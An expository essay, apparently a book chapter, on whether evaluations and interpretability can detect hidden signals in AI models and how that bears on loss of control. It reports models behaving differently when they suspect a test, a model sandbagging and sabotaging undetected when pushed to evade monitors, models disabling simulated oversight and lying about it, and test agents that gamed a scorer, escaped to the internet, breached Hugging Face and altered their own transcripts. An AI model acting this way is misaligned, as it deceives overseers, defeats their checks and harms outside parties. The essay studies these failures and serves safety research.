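Low rates of models showing that they have noticed a test are not very reassuring either. Heidari and colleagues looked for an internal signal of being tested in six open models. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluation, then averaged the differences in the model's activations to get a direction along which they could score other prompts. At the best layer of each model, the score separated test questions from real conversations with an AUC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no hint that it had noticed a test, and prompts with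 higher scores were hardly more likely to produce one, with a correlation of at most 0.19.

The internal signal and the remarks are related, though. When the researchers pushed activations towards the "test" side, the models mentioned tests more. In one small model, the average score for such mentions rose by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

A weakness of the internal measure is that it depends on the prompts researchers choose to define the direction. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) wrapped identical tasks in different wordings and found that the wording changes which models appear most aware. Averaging over several wordings helps, but adding more test questions does not.

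### Whether it changes behaviour

The most direct way to find out whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour is to change the internal signal and observe the result. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, did this with three open models that reason in writing before they answer. They first collected passages of reasoning about whether the model was being tested, and trained a simple classifier to distinguish the activations behind these passages from those behind ordinary reasoning, which it did with 93% to 95% accuracy. They then edited the parameters most closely aligned with the classifier's direction to strengthen or weaken the signal. In QwQ, one of the models, weakening the signal cut the share of answers that mentioned a test from 17.7% to 0.8%.

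To measure the effect on behaviour, the researchers gave the models 150 harmful tasks, such as using a document tool to forge an academic transcript. Each task had one version with a real name, such as Stanford University, and one with an obviously fake name, such as Test University. The table shows how often each model carried out the real-name versions.

| Model | Unmodified | Signal weakened | Signal strengthened |
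|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3 | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Distill-Qwen | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

Qwen3 is the worrying case because it carried out twice as many harmful tasks once the signal was weaker, which suggests that it had behaved more safely when it suspected a test. But the other two models became safer, as if they had been treating some tasks as harmless exercises. All three unmodified models also forged documents much more readily for fake institutions than for real ones. A safety test full of invented names could therefore make such models look more dangerous than they are.

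The evidence that suspicion of being tested restrains Qwen3 is also mixed. If it does, strengthening the signal should have reduced compliance with harmful requests, but compliance rose slightly. Editing the parameters may have changed more than the model's suspicion. Abdelnabi and Salem also found no significant change in compliance on two other sets of harmful requests, where another model had to judge long written answers.

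Nayan and colleagues simply told models about their situation. On average, the 35 open models they tested complied with 18.0% of harmful requests. The rate fell to 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, as one would expect if models behave better when watched. But it fell even further, to 12.2%, when the prompt added that the situation was real. Perhaps any reminder that the answer matters makes these models more careful. Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and wording showed a statistically significant effect.

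A model that remarks "this may be a test" does not necessarily act on that remark. The experiments show that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, but the size and even the direction of the change vary between models. Testers therefore cannot assume that their results are too optimistic, or correct them by a standard amount.

A good test result is hard to interpret when the model may have recognised the test, as with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task exceeds its authorisation. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. A critical post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, objects to what it calls OpenAI's headline evidence. In this test, researchers hid a second prize in the software around a hard hacking problem, and Astra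 made no attempt to take it. The post calls the set-up contrived and notes that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half the runs.

Astra had a perfect record in the half of the runs where it didn't mention a test, which is good evidence in its favour if it took those runs as real. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so Astra may have taken all the runs as tests. OpenAI later added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

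### More realistic tests

Many tests are unrealistic, and testers can improve them. Souly and colleagues started from Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model simulates the users and computer systems that another model interacts with. Its simulations often included suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake outputs. The researchers studied how a real coding assistant works and rebuilt the simulation to match. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model distinguished the rebuilt simulation from real work only 62% of the time, and most models did worse than chance.

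The models could still recognise the sabotage tests, often because the tasks were unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues argue that this may be unavoidable but is less of a problem than it seems. If a model would be just as suspicious of the same sensitive task in real use, *r* and *f* are equal and the test remains accurate. This argument depends on real tasks being as sensitive as the test tasks, and most are not yet.

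In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used more computing power for each step of a Petri simulation. The simulator drafted four versions of the step and revised each one twice, using criticism from a copy of the model under test. The copy then chose the most realistic version. They measured realism by showing the model a finished simulation next to a real conversation and asking which was more realistic. The model would pick a perfect simulation 50% of the time.

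| Model under test | Ordinary simulation wins | Revised simulation wins |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The revised simulations are an improvement, but they are still usually easy to tell from real use. Using the extra computing power for longer, less realistic simulations uncovered more misbehaviour, and Ahlqvist and colleagues think this is the better choice for current models, which rarely appear to game their tests.

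Making the scenarios more realistic raised measured misbehaviour in three of the models and lowered it in GPT-5.5. Suspicion of being tested was not the only cause, because the revised scenarios were also subtler. Much of GPT-5.5's misbehaviour had been drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator about blatant wrongdoing, and the realistic versions contained no wrongdoing that blatant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused obviously harmful requests, but it often went along with harmful requests that were part of routine work, even after noting the problem in its reasoning.

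## What inspection can and cannot find

If a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, people have a reason to look inside it. Interpretability researchers can now read parts of large language models, so the argument's first premise, opacity, needs re-examining.

Researchers learned early on, from pictures, that a convincing interpretation of a network's internals can be wrong. An interpretation is therefore only as reliable as the test used to check it.

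### Maps of important pixels

A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that mattered most to a network's answer. In the simplest kind, a program calculates how much slightly brightening each individual pixel would change the network's score for "bird", and marks the pixels with the largest effect. Other methods modify this calculation to get cleaner pictures.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and made new saliency maps at each stage. Randomising the parameters destroys what the network has learned, so a map of that learning should change. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared the maps with those of properly trained networks.

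The simple maps and a method called GradCAM passed both tests. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed because their maps hardly changed even when every parameter was random. With some other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. An edge detector produced similar pictures without using a network, since anything that traces outlines will highlight the bird. People had trusted the maps because of that highlighting.

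Lapuschkin and colleagues avoided this trap. After finding the copyright tag in the horse photographs, they removed it and saw the score for "horse" fall. But even an accurate map shows only where the important pixels are, not what about them matters. It would also be of little use for the signal of race in medical images, which was spread over almost the whole picture.

### Splitting activations into features

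In a language model, a single unit typically responds to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis explains this by supposing that a network represents more concepts than it has units, and gives each concept a direction, meaning a pattern across many units. An activation *x* is then a sum of a few such directions:

*x* = *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + *a*₃*f*₃ + …

Each *f* is a concept's direction and each *a* is its strength, and most of the strengths are zero. A sparse autoencoder is a network that tries to recover the directions, or features, by minimising this quantity:

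(error in rebuilding *x*)² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

Suppose an activation is (3, 4), and the available features are "cat" at (1, 0), "law" at (0, 1) and "French" at (0.6, 0.8). Three units of "cat" and four of "law" rebuild the activation exactly, with a total strength of 7. Five units of "French" also rebuild it exactly, with a total strength of 5. The autoencoder will use "French" because that total is lower, which is a mistake if the text was about a lawsuit over a cat.

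After training, researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check these labels against. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. As in real models, some features were much more common than others. Four leading types of autoencoder all rebuilt the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%.

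Almost all the features the autoencoders recovered were common. This is a serious gap for anyone looking for hidden signals, because the autoencoders would probably miss a trigger that occurs in one conversation in 100,000.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while forcing some of the autoencoders' parts to stay random, or close to it. These versions scored about as well as normal ones on the standard tests, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily people can interpret the features and 0.73 against 0.72 for how well the features work for editing the model. Good scores on these tests are therefore poor evidence that the normal features are meaningful, though the result doesn't prove that they are meaningless.

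Autoencoders can be tested more practically by checking whether they help with a specific task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They trained classifiers to answer the questions from a model's activations using five standard methods, then added autoencoder features as another option. When they picked the most promising method for each dataset, the extra option slightly lowered the average score. It gave no meaningful improvement when data were scarce or unbalanced. With mislabelled data, the features did no better than a standard method, and they often did worse when conditions changed.

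These questions were about things people had already named, but the appeal of autoencoders is that they might turn up something nobody had thought of. Kantamneni and colleagues looked into this too. They used autoencoder features to find spurious cues and errors in some datasets, but found the same ones with simpler methods.

### Tracing the steps of an answer

Features are more informative if researchers can see how one leads to another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced these links in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement model that imitates part of the original using 30 million features, most of them inactive at any moment. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, with nodes for features and arrows for the influence of one feature on another. The graph also has "error nodes" for whatever the replacement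 fails to reproduce, which researchers cannot interpret.

When the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. It also had a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by intervening on the original. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a plausible graph alone, because the researchers predicted the effect of the change before making it.

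"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Even in those cases, the paper says, the graphs showed only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, and the published examples are the successes. Each graph covers just one prompt, so a company that understood exactly how its model named the capital of Texas would still need a new analysis for a question about fishing trips.

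### Reading a model's activations as words

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic took a different approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. For each layer they calculate a matrix:

*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*

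Here *h* is an activation at that layer and *h*_final is the activation at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in *h* affects *h*_final, and the average covers 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by *J* and then applying the model's usual final step gives a ranked list of words. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that a few such words can describe.

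The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared on the list just before the model answered. When they swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". Across many trials, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

The J-lens can also detect words that the model does not write. It sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional" when a model was being tested, and suppressing them could bring out malicious behaviour that had not been visible before. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the words it showed included "secretly" and "trick".

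The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Despite this small share, it has a large effect on what the model can report, though it is not involved in most of what the model does. According to Anthropic, Claude could still converse normally when researchers prevented it from using the J-space, but it lost its more complex reasoning.

A model can rely on a property of its input that the J-lens does not pick up. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in the past tense and asked it to predict the next word. The model used the correct tense, but the word "past" never appeared on the J-lens's list of words. It did appear when they asked the model when the events took place. If the J-lens can miss something as ordinary as verb tense, a signal that has no name seems even less likely to appear on the list.

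Whole sentences can express more than single words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary language and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A description scored higher when the rebuilt activation was more accurate. The descriptions eventually captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

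This score does not require the descriptions to be true, and they often contain false details. For a text about a dynasty, for example, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and check those themes by other means.

Inspection can uncover an unanticipated signal and lead engineers to its source. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt written in English. The descriptions researchers used to inspect the model suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker because of slight, misleading cues. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. Following up on the descriptions, they found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts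 into English but left the answers in other languages.

The first premise therefore has to be weaker than it once was. People with full access to a large model can explain some of its answers and sometimes find a cause they had not suspected, but they cannot yet inspect a model and be sure they have found everything it relies on.

### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can test how well inspection works by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, describes an experiment of this kind by Samuel Marks and colleagues. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model, a network that scores answers during training. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who did not know the objective, then investigated the model using behavioural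 tests, interpretability tools and samples of the training data.

Three of the four teams found the objective. The fourth had no access to the training data, which the others relied on heavily. This is encouraging for developers, who have their own data, but less so for outside inspectors. Access to the data would also help little with subliminal learning, where the number lists look harmless to anyone who reads them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave AI agents the same model to investigate, and agents that could use natural language autoencoders sometimes succeeded without the data.

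One model provides little evidence, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic, and another subtly favoured Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They trained all the models not to admit to these behaviours. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made 10 guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

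| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus answers that begin with words another model chose | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus the model's attempts to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus the model's continuations of varied pieces of text | 58.0% |

None of the three best tools looks inside the model. Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall, although they helped with models that expressed scepticism about AI regulation. In one group of runs, the agent found this behaviour 8 times out of 16 with an autoencoder and once without. Steering the models towards honesty backfired because they often falsely admitted to misbehaviour, which misled the agent.

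The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest. With the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group is most like a model that has developed a hidden objective by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

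The agent caused some of these failures. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about coding and puzzles. A more capable investigator might do better, but there may be a limit. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone training a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient method can detect.

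### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied odd behaviour that had arisen in models on its own. They prompted Google's Gemma to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Gemma's usual answer was that randomNum(10, 2) gives numbers from 2 to 9, as the names suggest, but the code gives numbers from 2 to 11. The mistake appeared in 26 of 30 answers, and in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". This showed that Gemma had been relying on the names instead of the arithmetic.

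An AI agent can run the whole process automatically. It reads a model's answers, picks out unexpected ones, guesses at causes, and tests each guess by editing the prompt. An investigation costs about $1 to $2. With shortcuts, engineers had to suspect a signal before they could test for it. An agent eases this problem because it can test thousands of suspicions cheaply, but it still has to think of the right one, and someone or something has to notice that the behaviour is odd.

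Karvonen and colleagues then used the results to test interpretability tools. They showed another agent a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. The agent could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the three made its predictions more accurate, even when the researchers changed the agent or the settings.

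The tools' output usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. An investigator could learn from such a tool that a model had represented "max" and "min" without learning that the names were causing the error.

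The test excluded methods that alter activations, such as swapping Texas for California, because using them comes close to running the experiment the agent was supposed to predict. So the result counts only against reading activations, not against interpretability as a whole. The test was still stricter than most, and the same kinds of tool had done well at finding planted behaviours.

### What models write about their reasoning

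Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone can read this without special tools, and developers use other models to monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. This monitoring is useful only if the written reasoning reflects what determines the answer.

Researchers often use hints to test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful. They add a remark to a question suggesting that the answer is B, and count how many answers switch to B. If 100 answers switch and only 40 of the chains of thought mention the remark, the other 60 left out what changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026), a review of this research, reports that models trained to reason in writing are considerably more faithful by such measures than other models. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined ordinary questions without hints and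 found that these models are better but still not entirely faithful. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it differently each time.

*Lie to Me* also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader can use the text to catch what matters. Every statement in a chain of thought can be true, but the reader can still miss the factor that decided the answer if the model leaves it out. This is the main worry with unanticipated signals, since a reader who has not thought of a signal will not notice that it is missing.

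Hints may also make the problem look easier than it is. Karvonen and colleagues cite a study in which a method improved results by 35 percentage points in tests with hints, but by only 2 points on more general questions. In their own investigations, they found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the written reasoning.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors, it underperformed on purpose without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting lower monitorability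 "across most output token lengths".

OpenAI points out that these results come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. It found no sign of the model hiding reasoning in text that seems to be about something else, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But a model can misbehave less often and also become harder to catch when it does, which makes the drop in misbehavior harder to confirm.

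Later models may write down even less of their reasoning. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes activations through the same layers several times and so does more of its computation before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that this alarmed several safety experts, mostly because they feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

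### Asking a model what it has detected

Another idea is to train a system to answer questions about what a model has picked up. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explain why this could go wrong. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief could steal the diamond and tamper with a camera so that the diamond still appears in place. The people watching would not know about the tampering, but the AI might represent it internally because this helps it predict the footage.

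Suppose engineers train a "reporter" to read the AI's internals and answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" They take 1,000 cases, watch the footage and label each one yes or no. One possible reporter bases its answers on what the AI has detected. Another predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. If all 1,000 labels are correct, both reporters get a perfect score, and training cannot distinguish them. Their answers differ only when the footage would fool a person, and the engineers built the reporter for those cases.

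Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If thieves fooled the human labellers in 10 of the 1,000 cases, the reporter that repeats human beliefs still matches every label, while the honest one matches only 990, so training favours the wrong reporter. More careful labelling reduces mistakes but cannot help with tampering that no human could detect.

Christiano and colleagues considered many remedies and found a way each could fail. They were looking for worst cases, so this doesn't show that real networks would learn to repeat human beliefs. It is an open question which kind of reporter is easier to learn. But a reporter's high score on questions that people can answer is not evidence about its other answers.

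Current tools have versions of this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that researchers can train activation oracles only on questions whose answers they already know, and then have to hope the oracles generalise. Natural language autoencoders don't need known answers, but their descriptions can be false.

A partial solution is to use labels that do not depend on anyone's beliefs. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and took the correct answers from running the edits, so an answer was not marked correct just because people expected it. The trained models did substantially better than untrained ones, including on prompts from a source not used in training. But this works only for questions that an experiment can settle, and in the story of the vault nobody knows that there is anything to check.

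### Models that people can read from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that explaining black boxes is often the wrong approach. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the black box in every case, people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in about one case in ten, and the person affected cannot tell whether their case is one of those.

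Rudin also disputes the common belief that a readable model must be less accurate. A few rules about a person's age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used. She expects this to hold more generally because, when many different models do about equally well on the same data, there is a good chance that one of them is simple. This multiplicity, which D'Amour and colleagues treated as a danger, also lets engineers choose a readable model.

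The pneumonia project supports her view, because its later, readable model was no less accurate. A readable model can still contain an unanticipated signal, as this one did with asthma, but the signal is much easier to find.

The usual reply to Rudin is that her best examples involve tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. X-rays and letters do not come with such columns, and people want a neural network to find the useful patterns in them. Rudin and her colleagues have built image classifiers that justify an answer by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, but a neural network still determines which parts count as similar.

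A hospital that predicts risk from patients' files can therefore follow Rudin's advice to use a readable model, and probably should. That advice doesn't work for a company that wants an agent to write software, because nobody has built a readable model that does this nearly as well as a large language model.

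## From hidden signals to a loss of control

A network that mislabels a cow as a camel is still under its owners' control, because they can correct the label, retrain the network or stop using it. The fifth premise of the argument is that people may fail to notice or correct a system's behaviour while correction is still possible. A hidden signal alone is not enough to cause that failure, and how much more is needed depends partly on what "loss of control" means.

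### What counts as losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review by a large group of experts, uses "loss of control" only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". It treats these scenarios as hypothetical. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition and bases its advice to emergency planners on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible".

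Other definitions are less strict. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, survey how different fields use the term. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and does not require the loss to last. Safety engineers define the term even more broadly. They consider control lost whenever a system leaves the limits that keep it safe, which can happen even if every part works as intended. The survey also distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight.

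*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticises most of this literature for never defining control itself. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control is then a matter of degree, and depends on whose control is in question and over what. A hospital could lose control of which patients it sends home while keeping control of its budget. On this view, people can lose some control to very limited AI systems, even if the systems gain none. If fake evidence written by AI overwhelms a court, the court loses some control over its work, although no AI system gains it.

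*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades events by their severity and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction.

The five premises rest on a definition between the extremes, in which control is lost when people can no longer notice, judge or correct what a system does in time to make a difference. The loss need not be permanent, but a lapse that people correct before it matters does not count.

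### How a hidden signal interferes with control

Noticing, judging and correcting roughly match the three stages of what Chin and colleagues call a control loop. Someone senses what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses again to check whether the intervention worked. If one stage fails, the others may be of little use. In 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447. The pilots could still move the controls, much as Wiener's patient with ataxia could still move his limbs, but their airspeed readings were unreliable, which led to the crash.

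A hidden signal can interfere with sensing by making a system look better than it is. Chin and colleagues list bias and delay among the ways sensing can fail. Bias inflated the X-ray networks' scores at their own hospitals, and it can affect any test that a model recognises. Delay was the problem with the asthma records, which would have revealed the danger only after patients had died.

People may be unable to judge a system's decisions even when they can see everything it does. Doctors could reject the asthma rating because they understood the records, but they would have no such basis for judging a rating that came from a faint pattern in an X-ray. Many organisations would respond by requiring a person to approve each decision. Chin and colleagues warn that this can fail predictably, because a person overseeing a process that is too complex for them will often do nothing, and their approval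 becomes a formality.

Intervening is hard when people know about a signal but cannot remove it, as with race in X-rays, traits passed on through number lists and misaligned behaviour that returns with the right cue. People could still switch off every one of these systems, even where a more precise correction is difficult. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby argued that a controller needs at least enough different responses to counter the disturbances it faces, a principle he called requisite variety. An operator who has only an off switch has two responses, leaving the system running or shutting it down. That is enough for a photo-sorting program, but a hospital that can no longer manage its admissions without a model will probably leave it running even if it is flawed.

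### What turns a failure into a loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for the severe scenarios it describes. Systems must be capable of undermining human control, they must tend to use those capabilities harmfully, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. The last condition covers how critical the setting is, what the system can reach (such as the internet or cloud computers), and what it has permission to do. These conditions suit a system that works against its operators. A system that merely relies on a bad signal can escape correction in less dramatic ways, for which four additional conditions seem to matter most.

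The system needs authority to act. A classifier that prints "low risk" on a screen leaves the decision to a doctor, but one that discharges patients automatically does not. People can grant this authority through permissions, or a capable agent can obtain access for itself.

Speed matters because correction takes time. Suppose a discharge model runs in *n* hospitals, makes *d* decisions a day in each and gets a share *e* of them wrong, and people take *t* days to correct it. The number of wrong decisions is then:

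*n* × *d* × *e* × *t*

If a system at one hospital makes 20 decisions a day with an error rate of 1%, and the problem takes 30 days to correct, 6 patients receive the wrong decision. A system that made 2,000 decisions a day at the same error rate would get 600 wrong in the same 30 days.

By the same formula, the model that made 6 wrong decisions a month in one hospital would make 6,000 in 1,000 hospitals. Each hospital would still see only 6 odd cases, which could easily pass for bad luck, so the error might go unnoticed unless someone pooled the records. Copies of a model are also poor checks on each other. If two reviewers each miss 5% of errors and their mistakes are independent, both miss the same error only 0.25% of the time. That rises to 5% if the second reviewer is a copy of the first, because it misses the same errors and the second review catches nothing new.

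Finally, something must keep people from correcting the system once they know about the problem. They may have come to depend on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it. In another experiment, with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct a mistaken AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. The system may also resist correction, and instrumental convergence gives some reason to expect this from capable agents with goals. In laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Dependence and resistance both increase *t* in the formula, possibly without limit.

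Dean Pomerleau's Humvee, which swerved at a bridge because the grass its neural network used for steering had disappeared, met some of these conditions. The network controlled the steering wheel and acted within seconds. But it drove only one vehicle, Pomerleau was sitting in it and knew how to drive, and nothing stopped him from taking the wheel. He noticed, judged and corrected the error in time, without knowing its cause.

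If the same network had driven 10,000 vehicles with no one at the wheel, many might have crashed at bridges on the same day. That would have been a disaster, but the company could still have recalled the vehicles. The strictest definitions of loss of control would be met only if a recall were nearly impossible, perhaps because a city could no longer deliver food without the vehicles.

Evidence that current systems would resist correction is limited. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to an active loss of control, including strategic deception, goal misgeneralisation and self-preservation. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property and would generalise to real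 use. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, a rating of the quality of the evidence, not a probability. No study scored highly on generalising to real use, mostly because the set-ups were artificial. Two studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise states that the evidence concerns component capabilities, not current systems' ability to cause a full loss of control. Uuk and colleagues covered only systems available up to mid-2025 and note that the most dangerous properties may be impossible to test realistically without irresponsible risks. An unplanned test took place in July 2026.

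### The attack on Hugging Face

That month, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It used a set of problems called ExploitGym and ran the models as agents, with weaker safeguards than its public products. The agents were meant to work alone and without the internet. But many found ways to communicate, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

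At OpenAI's invitation, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, sent three people to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine.

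Some of the problems were unintentionally impossible, and the agents given them looked for ways to cheat. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any problem. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would also check whether they had found the answer legitimately. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on agents searching for solutions online, though it agrees that ideas about the scorer led them to continue.

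The scorer did not perform the check. The agents had read a public description of ExploitGym, but OpenAI was using a different version, so the attack did nothing to improve their scores.

OpenAI's attempts to control the agents failed at each stage of the loop. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and getting unauthorised internet access, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise how serious this was. Their fixes for some of the weaknesses happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI then resumed the tests, and by 8 July the agents had set up another board.

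The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July without OpenAI's knowledge. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, and that OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July about unusual activity prompted OpenAI to begin stopping the tests, and the following day it traced the attack to its own agents.

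| | Humvee, 1991 | OpenAI's agents, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to act | Steering, which Pomerleau had given it | Access to outside systems, which the agents obtained themselves |
| Speed | Seconds | Hundreds of agents joined within days |
| Same error in many copies | No | Yes, in about 700 agents |
| Dependence on the system | None | None, since these were tests |
| Resistance to correction | None | Some agents altered records of their own actions |
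| Time until people intervened | Moments | Eight days from the start of the attack |

People need accurate records to notice and judge what a system has done, but Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, but the same alterations could have misled a human investigator.

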